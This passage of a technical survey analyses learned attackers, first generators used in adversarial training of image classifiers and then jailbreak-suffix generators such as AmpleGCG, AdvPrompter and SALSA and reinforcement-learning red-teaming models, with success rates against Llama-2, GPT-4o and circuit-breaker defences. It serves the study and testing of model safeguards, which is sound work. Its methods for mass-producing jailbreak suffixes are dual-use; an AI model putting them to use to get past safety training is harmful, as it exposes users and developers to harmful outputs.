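The classifier trained against the image-only attacker was no more robust than an undefended one. When the attacker also received the gradient, the resulting classifier was more accurate under PGD than the PGD-trained one and took about half the time to train. Jiang and colleagues copied the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so the 4-point lead could partly come from differences in training. On CIFAR-100, they trained their own baseline and the lead was similar. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 22.1% after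 PGD training, 26.7% after training with the gradient attacker and 29.8% with the two-step attacker.

The gradient attacker is semi-amortized. Its weights store what it has learned from many images, but each new image still needs a forward and a backward pass through the current classifier. It therefore needs white-box access or a surrogate, as PGD does, and saves less time than a pure generator would. Jiang and colleagues' image-only attacker took less than a quarter of the time PGD took, and their two-step attacker took about 60%.

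For a fixed classifier, the image determines the best perturbation. During adversarial training, however, the classifier changes with every batch, and a generator that takes only the image as input can adapt only by updating its own weights. In the earlier linear example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the best perturbation lowered the margin by 0.35. If training changes the second weight to +1, the same perturbation lowers it by only 0.15, and the generator has to learn a new pattern. The gradient attacker needs no retraining because the gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of −y·w, and taking its sign and multiplying by ε gives the best perturbation for any weights.

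This would explain why Baluja and Fischer's digit generators gained so little from seeing the classifier's activations. Their classifier was frozen, so a generator had time to learn it. (Activations are also less useful to an attacker than gradients.)

Access to the classifier's current gradients may also explain why Wang and Yu's image-only generator trained a fairly robust CIFAR-10 classifier while Jiang and colleagues' trained one that PGD broke completely. Wang and Yu updated their generator several times on the same images the classifier was about to train on, so the generator received those gradients through its weight updates. This makes it semi-amortized during training too. On MNIST, the 25 generator steps for each classifier step used more passes through the classifier than ten-step PGD would have.

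Jiang and colleagues attribute the image-only attacker's failure to unstable training. Instability is hard to separate from missing information, because an attacker that always lags behind its target also makes training unstable. The 0.01% result shows that this attacker failed to keep up, but not that every image-only generator must fail as badly.

*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* gives the strongest evidence that gradients matter more than what the attacker has stored. Its recurrent network has only 120 parameters and handles each pixel separately, so it can store almost nothing about particular images or the classifier and has to work by using the gradients well. On CIFAR-10, training classifiers against this network instead of PGD raised their lowest accuracy across several attacks from 40.8% to 42.9% for VGG-16 and from 45.1% to 46.0% for a Wide ResNet.

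### A recursive, random attacker

Jang et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, argued that a deterministic generator that makes one perturbation per image is too limited. They built a recursive, stochastic generator, which applies itself repeatedly and uses random input, so it can attack the same image in different ways. They reported that classifiers trained against it were more robust under a range of attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

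*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* retested the method with Jang et al.'s code and recommended settings. The table shows each classifier's lowest accuracy over the attacks tried, which included 100-step PGD.

| Classifier | Trained against PGD | Trained against Jang et al.'s generator |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.8% | 34.3% |
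| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 45.1% | 44.2% |

The retest also used the generator directly as an attack, with ten steps, on 18 combinations of classifier and defence. Ten-step PGD reduced accuracy further in every case, even on the classifiers that had trained against the generator. The diversity of the generator's attacks didn't make up for their weakness, and the generator was also slow. One pass through the training images took 1,972 seconds with it, compared with 269 for the 120-parameter network. The retest comes from a paper that proposed a rival method, but it compares Jang et al.'s generator with plain PGD training, in which its researchers had less of a stake.

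### AutoAttack as a check

Accuracy under PGD can overstate a classifier's robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes. When a classifier is nearly certain of the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that it rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a constant greater than 1 can make it more certain without changing any of its decisions.

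Their ensemble, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on every image and counts the classifier as wrong if any of them works:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack with a loss that compares the gap between the correct class's score and its closest rival's with the spread among the top scores, so rescaling has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
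- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores and up to 5,000 queries.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers in the main tests had lower accuracy than their original papers reported, and 13 of them were more than 10 points lower.

Jang et al.'s classifiers were among those tested. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, Jang et al. had reported 94.6% accuracy, 5 points above Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier. Croce and Hein's two versions of PGD left 94.1% and 93.6%, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.0%. The full ensemble eliminated the lead, leaving 88.0% for Jang et al. and 88.5% for Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, Jang et al.'s small ResNet-20 fell from a reported 37.4% to 35.0%, and Mądry and colleagues' much larger network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. Network size may explain some of the remaining 9-point gap,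 although another small network on the list, a ResNet-18, kept 43.2%.

These tests don't include Wang and Yu's or Jiang and colleagues' classifiers. Jiang and colleagues' preprint reports no AutoAttack result, and their released code lists scripts only for PGD and for Carlini and Wagner's attack. They did check for misleading gradients and found, for example, that random perturbations were much weaker than PGD, as they should be. But when they trained with a smaller gradient attacker, the classifier kept 53.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD and only 42.7% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Some of the lead over PGD training could therefore disappear under AutoAttack.

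Jiang and colleagues' highest figures are the least reliable. They added their attacker to adversarial interpolation training and reported 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 61.7% for the method alone. The developers of adversarial interpolation training had claimed 68.7% for the original version, but when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 36.5%. Accuracy was 71.4% under their version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, so much of the apparent robustness came from that loss giving the attacker poor directions.

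### How generator-trained classifiers rank

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. It covered more than 120 defences by 2022. A classifier's accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on its true robustness, and later attacks can only lower that limit. On CIFAR-10, the limits are 35.0% for Jang et al., 44.3% for Wang and Yu, 52.1% for Jiang and colleagues' two-step attacker, and 54.1% for the best classifier in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*.

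By 2020, the best classifier on Croce and Hein's list, which used extra training data, kept 59.5% accuracy under all four attacks, and four others kept more than 52.1%. Jang et al.'s classifier ranked 18th of 25. Apart from the interpolation result, none of these generator-trained classifiers can be competitive today, because ranking high on a leaderboard only gets harder as defences are added.

These limits may not apply to later generator-based defences. Generators may also be more useful when a classifier must defend against several kinds of perturbation, since running a separate search for each one multiplies the computation needed for training. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) trained a noise generator for this purpose in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*.

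## Text generators trained on the output of token search

Because gradients can't pass back through a choice of tokens, one way to train a text generator is by regression, which means running GCG on many harmful requests, storing the strings that work, and training a model to write similar ones. Researchers can then compare the generator directly with the search that produced its training data. In published comparisons, the generator usually succeeds on more requests, but it usually gets a hundred or more attempts where the search gets one.

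### AmpleGCG

GCG returns the suffix, a string added to the prompt, that has the lowest loss. The loss measures how improbable a fixed compliant opening is as the start of the target's reply, which is only a proxy for whether the reply is harmful. Liao and Sun (2024) found in *AmpleGCG* that this proxy often fails on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open Meta model with strong safety training. The loss is a sum over all the tokens of the opening, so it can be low while the first token is still improbable. The model then begins with a refusal and continues to refuse, since each token depends on the earlier ones.

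Many suffixes with a higher loss worked. Liao and Sun tried all 256 candidates from each step of the search on the target. On 30 requests, the share with at least one successful suffix rose from 20% to 77%. They found about 12,000 successful suffixes per broken request.

Liao and Sun then ran this procedure on 445 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. A suffix passed the filter only if a list of refusal phrases and a scoring model called Beaver-Cost both classed the target's reply as harmful. The search found successful suffixes for 318 of the requests. They sampled up to 200 of these suffixes per request and fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model to write a suffix when given a request.

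The table shows their results against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 requests that were not in the training data. An attack counts as breaking a request if any of its suffixes works. The times are for generating the suffixes for all 100 requests on one GPU.

| Attack | Suffixes per request | ASR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on each request, lowest loss only | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG on each request, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
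| GCG on many requests jointly, lowest loss only | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG on many requests jointly, best of each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 3 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 35 minutes |

The first two rows understate what search can do. Liao and Sun drew 56 of the 100 test requests from the 127 that GCG had failed to break when it searched on each request separately, so individual search could hardly exceed 44%. The 257 suffixes from joint search broke 80% of those 56 requests, and AmpleGCG broke all of them with 1,000 suffixes. A suffix found on one request often works on another, and a separate search for each request can't take advantage of this.

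In the fairest comparison in the table, AmpleGCG and joint search each used 257 suffixes, and AmpleGCG broke 99% of requests, compared with 94% for joint search. On a typical broken request, only 12 of AmpleGCG's suffixes worked, compared with 30 from joint search. A single AmpleGCG suffix was therefore less than half as likely to succeed, but AmpleGCG broke more requests because its successes were spread more evenly across them.

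AmpleGCG's suffixes also differed more from each other, with an average edit distance (the number of small changes needed to turn one string into another) of 71, compared with 51 for joint search. Part of the difference may come from AmpleGCG's sampling method, group beam search, which penalizes repetition between groups of candidates.

Producing the training data takes most of the compute. If GCG ran at the same speed on the 445 training requests, it needed about 540 GPU-hours, and the target also had to answer a very large number of candidates so that they could be filtered. Joint search took 6 hours, and an attacker can reuse its suffixes on new requests. AmpleGCG used about 90 times as much search time to gain its five extra points.

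### AmpleGCG-Plus: more data and stricter judges

Liao and Sun trained on about 58,000 request-suffix pairs. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) used all 5.05 million pairs that passed a stricter filter. They also tightened the test on Llama-2-7B-Chat by requiring a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, to agree with Beaver-Cost.

| Suffixes per request | AmpleGCG, Beaver-Cost only | AmpleGCG, both judges | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges |
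|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| 400 | 99% | 93% | 97% |

The second judge lowered AmpleGCG's rates by 6 to 12 points, so some of its earlier successes were replies that did not refuse but contained nothing harmful. Under both judges, the new version does about as well with 100 suffixes as the old one does with 200.

Starting from a pretrained model helped more than adding data. With 100 suffixes, generators with random initial weights reached 74% to 78%, and pretrained ones reached 93% to 96%. This is surprising because the suffixes are gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps a model group similar requests and match them to kinds of suffix. They report a validation set of 50 requests, which cannot yield a rate of 93%, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

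For attacks on closed models, both generators trained on suffixes that GCG had optimized against four open models. Liao and Sun's generator succeeded on 92% of 50 requests to GPT-3.5 with 200 suffixes, while joint search succeeded on 56% with 140 suffixes. On GPT-4, the rates were 6% and 2%. Kumar and colleagues' generator succeeded on 12% of requests to GPT-4, three more requests than Liao and Sun's, and on 18% of requests to GPT-4o.

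AmpleGCG-Plus also attacked a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat defended by circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful replies. It drew harmful replies to none of the 100 test requests and to 10 of the 520 requests in the whole of AdvBench, which includes its training requests. Of the 65 suffixes that worked, 22 were already in its training data, so the generator partly repeats the output of token search and partly produces new suffixes.

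### AdvPrompter: search and fine-tuning in turn

GCG's gibberish is easy to catch with a filter that flags improbable text. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a generator to write readable suffixes by minimizing

−Σₜ (1/t) · log p_target(yₜ | x, q, earlier tokens of y) − λ · log p_base(q | x)

where x is the request, q the suffix and y the compliant opening. The first part is low when the target is likely to begin with y. The weight 1/t makes the first token count most, which addresses the weakness Liao and Sun found in GCG's loss. The second part is low when q reads as ordinary text to a plain language model, and λ sets how much readability matters. The generator starts as a copy of that language model, so readable text is already its habit.

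AmpleGCG learned from a finished collection of suffixes, whereas AdvPrompter's training alternates between search and fine-tuning. In the search, the generator proposes 48 possible next tokens, and the trainer scores each by its effect on the objective and keeps the most promising partial suffixes for the next round. The trainer then fine-tunes the generator on the best complete suffixes found so far. The fine-tuned generator proposes better tokens, which makes the next search more effective.

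Early in training, this search performed worse than AutoDAN, a per-input search for readable suffixes that uses the target's gradients. Later it matched or beat AutoDAN, although it used only the target's output probabilities. Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not produce an effective attacker.

The next table compares AdvPrompter with GCG on the requests in AdvPrompter's training set. The judge here is a list of refusal phrases.

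| Target | GCG on each request, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.1% | 56.7% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95.4% | 48.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.7% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 69.6% | 97.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 100% | 83.7% | 99.7% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 89.5% | 100% |

With one attempt each, the search led AdvPrompter by 10 to 47 points. Unfamiliar requests can't explain this gap, so it must come from the generator's capacity or training, or from the demand for readable text. Readability explains only part of it, because AutoDAN, which also has to write readable suffixes, led AdvPrompter by 10 to 36 points when it searched on each request. Giving AdvPrompter ten attempts closed most of the gap, except on the Vicuna-13B and Llama-2 targets. On requests outside the training set, its one-attempt success rate against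 Vicuna-7B fell to 33.4%, but ten attempts raised it to 87.5%.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. On new requests against Mistral-7B, AdvPrompter succeeded 54.3% of the time with one attempt per request when judged by the phrase list, compared with 46.2% for a single GCG suffix optimized on many requests. Under a stricter judge based on GPT-4, GCG was ahead, with 41.4% to AdvPrompter's 35.1%. Paulus and colleagues state that the order of the methods stayed the same, but it changed for this pair.

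Training against a 7B target took about 16 hours on two GPUs. A search for one request took 20 minutes or more, so training lasted about as long as 50 searches. When Paulus and colleagues used the trained generator to propose tokens for AutoDAN, the search reached similar or better success about ten times faster.

Readable suffixes transferred less well in the one direct test. Kumar and colleagues tried 200 AdvPrompter suffixes per request on GPT-4o and succeeded on 4% of requests, compared with 18% for AmpleGCG-Plus. They had trained AdvPrompter against one open model and AmpleGCG-Plus on suffixes from four, so readability may not explain the difference.

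*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) removed the need for output probabilities as well. Its generator writes a set of suffixes, and a statistical model predicts which are worth trying on the target. Another language model scores the target's replies, and fine-tuning makes the generator more likely to write suffixes like the high-scoring ones. The search saves queries, but it only chooses among suffixes the generator has already written, so new kinds of attack have to come from the fine-tuning.

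### SALSA: a generator that ignores the request

If suffixes carry over between requests, a generator may not need to read the request. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG suffixes optimized on one request often work on others. The best of 50 such suffixes for Llama-2 worked on 92% of harmful requests.

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) builds a generator on this idea, using 1,686 GCG suffixes from a public collection released with *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). GCG had optimized 1,274 of them against Gemma-2-2B, 299 against Qwen2.5-1.5B and 113 against Llama-3.1-8B. Each suffix came with a harmfulness score, but the paper describes removing only starting strings and duplicates, so weak suffixes may have remained.

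The generator is a small variational autoencoder trained on these suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam decode a random latent vector into a suffix, which they can add to any request. They tested SALSA on 100 AdvBench requests against Llama-2-13B-Chat, which is not one of the source models. The lower row of the table shows what the best-of-N success rate would be if every request had a 5% chance of success on each attempt.

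| Suffixes per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | 5% | 48% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
| Equal 5% chance on every request | 5% | 54% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The two rows are similar up to 25 suffixes, which suggests that most requests were about equally easy. The gap at 50 suggests that a smaller group was harder. GCG, which had optimized against this same model, broke 22% of requests with one suffix each. SALSA broke 96%, but each of its suffixes was about a quarter as likely to work as one of GCG's.

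The methods differ more clearly on GPT-4o because it left more room for improvement. With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 22% when trained on suffixes from several models, and on 1% when trained on suffixes for Llama-2 alone. Rajput and Subramanyam also drew 100 suffixes at random from SALSA's training corpus, and these succeeded on 32%. So 10 of the 23 percentage points by which SALSA beat the multi-model version of AmpleGCG-Plus came from a better corpus.

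The other 13 points are uncertain. If the generator and the corpus were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time in a test of this size. A generator that had only memorized its corpus could also beat random draws from it by repeating the most effective suffixes more often, although Rajput and Subramanyam argue that it could at best match them. Counting how many of the generator's suffixes appear in the corpus would help show whether the gain came from repetition.

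The paper's speed figure is also easy to misread, because the abstract reports a cut in generation time from 3.46 to 0.04 seconds per request in the same sentence that compares SALSA's success with that of optimization attacks. The 3.46 seconds is the time for AmpleGCG-Plus, which is itself a trained generator, while GCG took 366.85 seconds. SALSA is therefore about 85 times faster than another generator and nearly 9,000 times faster than GCG's search. These times exclude the 100 replies that the target has to produce for each request, which would probably take far longer than 3.46 seconds on a large model.

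### What the bound on SALSA guarantees

Rajput and Subramanyam give a mathematical reason to expect a student to do about as well as its corpus. Let J(s) be the share of requests on which suffix s works against a given target. The mean success of a distribution p over suffixes is then Σ p(s) · J(s), which is the success rate of one random draw. The total variation distance between distributions p and r is

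TV(p, r) = ½ Σ |p(s) − r(s)|

or the share of probability one would have to move to turn p into r. Their bound is

|mean success of the student − mean success of the corpus| ≤ TV(student, corpus)

The bound holds because J(s) lies between 0 and 1. Moving a given share of probability from one suffix to another can therefore change the mean by at most that share. If a generator reproduces the corpus in the right proportions 90% of the time and writes new strings otherwise, the distance is 0.1, and the generator's mean success is within 10 percentage points of the corpus's.

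The bound holds for any target, but it is weak when SALSA writes new suffixes, which is the most interesting case. The corpus distribution puts all its probability on 1,686 strings, so every new string adds to the distance, even one that differs from a stored suffix by a single token. If the generator wrote only new strings, the distance would be 1 and the bound would allow any success rate. The bound is therefore tight only if the generator mostly copies. Rajput and Subramanyam argue that their generator writes new suffixes that work, but they do not report the distance.

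The bound also applies to a single draw, whereas the experiments count a success if any of 100 draws works. For N independent draws, the corresponding limit is 1 − (1 − TV)ᴺ, so a distance of only 0.01 allows a difference of 63 percentage points at N = 100. The bound does not predict transfer either, because it limits how far the student's success rate can differ from the corpus's but does not imply that the corpus works on a new target.

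### How a student can beat its teacher

A generator can beat GCG because GCG's search is only approximate and picks a single suffix by a proxy loss. AmpleGCG trains on suffixes that a judge rated successful based on the target's replies, which is information that GCG doesn't use when it chooses a suffix. AmpleGCG can also try many suffixes per request. On the 100 requests in Liao and Sun's test, the lowest-loss suffix from joint search succeeded on 39%, while AmpleGCG with 257 suffixes succeeded on 99%. Joint search reached 94% when it also tried 257 suffixes, so the number of attempts accounts for most of the gap.

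The teacher was also weaker than it needed to be. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divided GCG's 500 steps into ten short runs, then continued the four most promising results. It chose among suffixes using both the average loss and the loss on the hardest requests. Over 200 test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of the single final suffix rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. A student that beats a default search may therefore not beat a well-run one, as with the longer image searches of Zhao and colleagues.

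Millidge's argument implies that a generator trained on stored attacks should stay close to them. AmpleGCG succeeded on all 56 requests that had defeated individual search, but GCG's joint search also broke 80% of them with 257 suffixes, so AmpleGCG's result does not necessarily contradict the argument.

The table shows which comparisons give both sides the same number of attempts and how much compute went into preparation.

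| Comparison | Attempts per request | Preparation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG and joint GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 257 each | about 540 GPU-hours of search against 6 | 99% against 94% |
| AdvPrompter and GCG on each request, Vicuna-7B | 1 each | 16 hours of training against about 20 minutes per request | 56.7% against 99.1% |
| AdvPrompter and joint GCG, Vicuna-7B, new requests | 10 each | 16 hours against about 56 | 87.5% against 82.7% |
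| SALSA and random draws from its corpus, GPT-4o | 100 each | same corpus, plus a small training run for SALSA | 45% against 32% |
| SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus, GPT-4o | 100 each | different corpora | 45% against 22% |
| SALSA and GCG, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 against 1 | SALSA's corpus came from other models | 96% against 22% |

AdvPrompter beat ten joint GCG suffixes on three of six targets, tied on one and did worse on two. Only SALSA's comparison with its own corpus comes close to equal attempts and equal compute, and SALSA's 13-point lead there is based on just 100 requests. A stronger test would give a broad search, such as Xiao, Wei and colleagues', as much compute as was used to train the generator and produce its training data, and let both try the same number of suffixes.

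## Red-teaming language models trained by reinforcement learning

AmpleGCG and SALSA learn from strings that a search has already found, but a red-teaming model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need them. It starts as an ordinary language model, writes test prompts, and receives a reward whenever a judge, which can be any program or model, rates the target's reply as bad. The method's best-known weakness is that the attacker ends up repeating much the same attack.

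### Four attackers from one language model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* compared four ways of turning Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, into an attacker. The target was a chatbot also based on Gopher. Each attacker wrote questions that could open a conversation, and a smaller model estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive.

The zero-shot attacker was Gopher with a one-line prompt. Its half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The few-shot attacker's prompt also included five of those questions, mostly ones that had drawn offensive replies. The supervised attacker was Gopher after one pass of fine-tuning on the successful questions. The last attacker was the supervised one trained further with reinforcement learning.

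Few-shot prompting raised the success rate with little loss of diversity, which the researchers measured with Self-BLEU. The supervised attacker succeeded about as often as the few-shot one but repeated itself more. Reinforcement learning was the most effective method. Its training loss combined the reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the researchers tried several penalty weights. At a weight of 0.4, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those of paid human adversaries. At 0.3, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word.

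The human adversaries also asked more offensive questions: 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning attackers and 2.3% for the zero-shot one. The researchers did not run a per-input search because they wanted questions that a real user might ask.

### Why maximizing reward narrows an attacker

Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes attack x, and r(x) the average reward for x. Plain reinforcement learning maximizes Σ p(x)·r(x), which is highest when all the probability is on the best attack and none is on attacks that are almost as good.

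The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the attacker and its starting model p₀, which is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the attacker's own output. It is zero if training has changed nothing. With a penalty weight λ, the problem becomes

maximize Σ p(x)·r(x) − λ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

To solve it, define a new distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into

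λ·log Z − λ · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at most zero and equals zero when p = p*. The best attacker is therefore the starting model with each attack's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose there are only three attacks. A succeeds 20% of the time, B 60% and C 70%. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The starting model mostly writes A. The last column gives the effective number of attacks, which is the number of equally likely attacks that would have the same entropy.

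| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C | Mean success | Effective number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 32.5% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40.9% | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 59% | 19% | 53.1% | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 40% | 60% | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

Lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the success rate by four percentage points but removes one of the two good attacks. As λ decreases, diversity rises before it falls, because the starting model puts most of its probability on a weak attack and mild reweighting spreads that probability out.

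The supervised Gopher attacker was fine-tuned on the starting model's own successes, which moves it toward a distribution proportional to p₀(x)·r(x). In the example, that distribution is 43% A, 46% B and 11% C, with a mean success rate of 44%. This is a single mild reweighting, which may be why the supervised attacker gained much less than the reinforcement-learning one.

The formula also shows why a small change in the Gopher penalty mattered so much. The loss gave the penalty a weight α and the reward 1 − α, so λ corresponds to α/(1 − α), provided the penalty is summed over a question's tokens. The reward was −log(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, so the exponential factor in the formula is (1 − c)^(−1/λ). For a question that always draws a reply with c = 0.9, this factor is about 32 at α = 0.4 and about 215 at α = 0.3. At c = 0.99, the factors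 are 1,000 and about 46,000. Because the reward has no upper limit, an attacker with a weak penalty gains a lot by moving from questions with c = 0.9 to questions with c = 0.99.

### Why the attacks read as ordinary text

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, while reinforcement-learning attackers mostly write fluent requests because a KL penalty, weighted by λ, keeps them close to the language model they start from. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can raise the probability of an attack that always works by at most a factor of exp(1/λ) relative to one that never does, which is about 150 at λ = 0.2. A particular string of 20 random tokens has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁹⁰ under the starting model, so λ would have to be below about 0.005 for that string to compete with ordinary text. AdvPrompter's readability term works the same way.

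Even without a penalty, the attacker tends to stay close to ordinary text, because policy gradient learns only from attacks that the attacker has tried. Batches in the recent studies hold around 1,500 attacks, so a kind of attack that the model writes once in a million tries would appear about once in 650 batches, and those studies trained for 24 batches. The attacker can still learn to write such an attack in steps if milder versions earn some reward, because raising the probability of one text also raises that of similar ones, but it learns nothing if everything it writes fails.

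Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, ran into this problem with a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model often identified the task as adversarial in its reasoning and then censored itself, so before training its attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded for 0% of held-out AdvBench requests and 0.5% of HarmBench requests. They added two rewards that don't depend on the attack working. One scores the prompt for keeping to the harmful goal and the assigned strategy, and the other scores the reasoning for staying committed to the task. After training, the success rates rose to 79.1% and 71.0% in a single turn. They did not test the extra rewards separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

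Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it a good attacker, because it still has to learn what works on the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several uncensored models with the same instructions and found single-turn success rates on AdvBench of 2.5% to 22.5%. Ordinary Qwen2.5-14B reached 23.3%, which rose to 79.1% after reinforcement learning.

### Rewards for variety

One way to prevent collapse is to reward differences within a batch. Casper and colleagues (2023) added a reward term that grows with the distance between the embeddings of the prompts in a batch, and their attacker collapsed without it. In the three-attack example, a crude version of this term is a weight w times the chance that two sampled attacks differ. With w = 0.2 and no KL penalty, the optimum is 37.5% B and 62.5% C, and mean success is 66.3%, less than four points below the maximum. A drops out without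 a KL penalty because the batch term favors adding an attack only if doing so lowers mean success slightly. Unlike the KL penalty, the batch term would also keep B if the starting model hardly ever wrote it, as long as training sampled it at all.

Curiosity-driven red-teaming (Hong et al., 2024) rewards the attacker for text that differs from its earlier output. This novelty reward shrinks each time the attacker repeats an attack, so the most rewarding attack changes during training. The method also uses an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over more possible outputs.

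Entropy has a drawback that follows from the same algebra. An entropy bonus of weight τ together with a KL penalty of weight λ gives the optimum

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(λ/(λ+τ)) · exp(r(x)/(λ+τ))

The exponent on p₀ is now less than 1, which flattens the starting model's distribution and gives improbable strings more weight. Most improbable strings are gibberish, so too large a bonus should make the text incoherent.

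Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this when they tried to stop their attacker from collapsing. They applied an entropy bonus to the first five tokens of each attack, where the strategy usually appears. Entropy stayed moderate when the bonus's maximum weight was 0.1, but at 0.15 it exploded and the attacks became incoherent. They also tried OPEFO, which rescales the updates to individual tokens to keep total entropy about constant. The table compares three attackers after 200 training steps, with eight attacks per AdvBench test request against GPT-4.1.

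| Entropy control | ASR | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Mean embedding distance (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bonus, maximum weight 0.1 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered success by ten points and added some variety, but mostly in the surface of the text. Without the bonus, the attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The bonus led it to also use documentaries, screenplays and training courses, all variations on the same harmless pretext. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that a remedy has to reward new strategies rather than new tokens.

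Lee and colleagues (2024) changed the training method instead, using a generative flow network (GFlowNet). A GFlowNet learns to sample each object in proportion to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the object with the highest reward. If the reward is p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/λ), the GFlowNet's target distribution is exactly the KL-penalized optimum p*, so it has the same ideal attacker as KL-penalized reinforcement learning but approaches it differently. A GFlowNet can also learn from stored attacks, including ones the current attacker rarely writes. This makes it less likely to forget a good attack that has dropped out of recent batches, but it still can't learn from attacks that have never been found.

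The OpenAI paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* separates generating goals from finding attacks that achieve them. A language model writes a long list of goals, or extracts them from an existing set of human attacks, and pairs each goal with a yes/no question for judging the target's reply. The reward is the probability that a judge model assigns to "yes", which the researchers average with a general moderation model's score for unsafe content. Because each goal has its own reward and its own best attack, an attacker that finds one kind of offensive reply can no longer get the full reward for all the other goals.

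This arrangement suits indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or tool output make a model do something its user did not ask for. The unwanted behaviour can be anything, so no single classifier can detect all of it.

Giving an attacker separate goals does not stop it from repeating similar attacks for any one goal. The researchers added a reward for staying close to an example attack, and varied the example from prompt to prompt. The attacks scored well on standard diversity metrics, but the researchers noticed that the attacker still relied on a small set of tactics. They therefore let it make several attempts. At each step it saw its earlier attacks, and it earned a higher reward if the new one both worked and differed from them in style or tactics. They report considerably more diverse attacks than earlier methods produced, for both prompt injection and unsafe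 content.

### Familiar goals and new ones

A reward for each goal also lets researchers test whether an attacker can handle goals it never trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training, as an attacker on 15 goals, such as insults, threats, profanity and sexual content. A larger model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways of disguising a request, and five yes/no questions for a judge. The researchers held out goals of a different type, mostly related to code, such as malware and programs that import nonexistent packages.

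| Goals | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Best model on validation | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 33.9% | 85% | A language model with the five questions |
| New | 20.9% | 29.4% | Fixed detectors from garak, an open testing toolkit |

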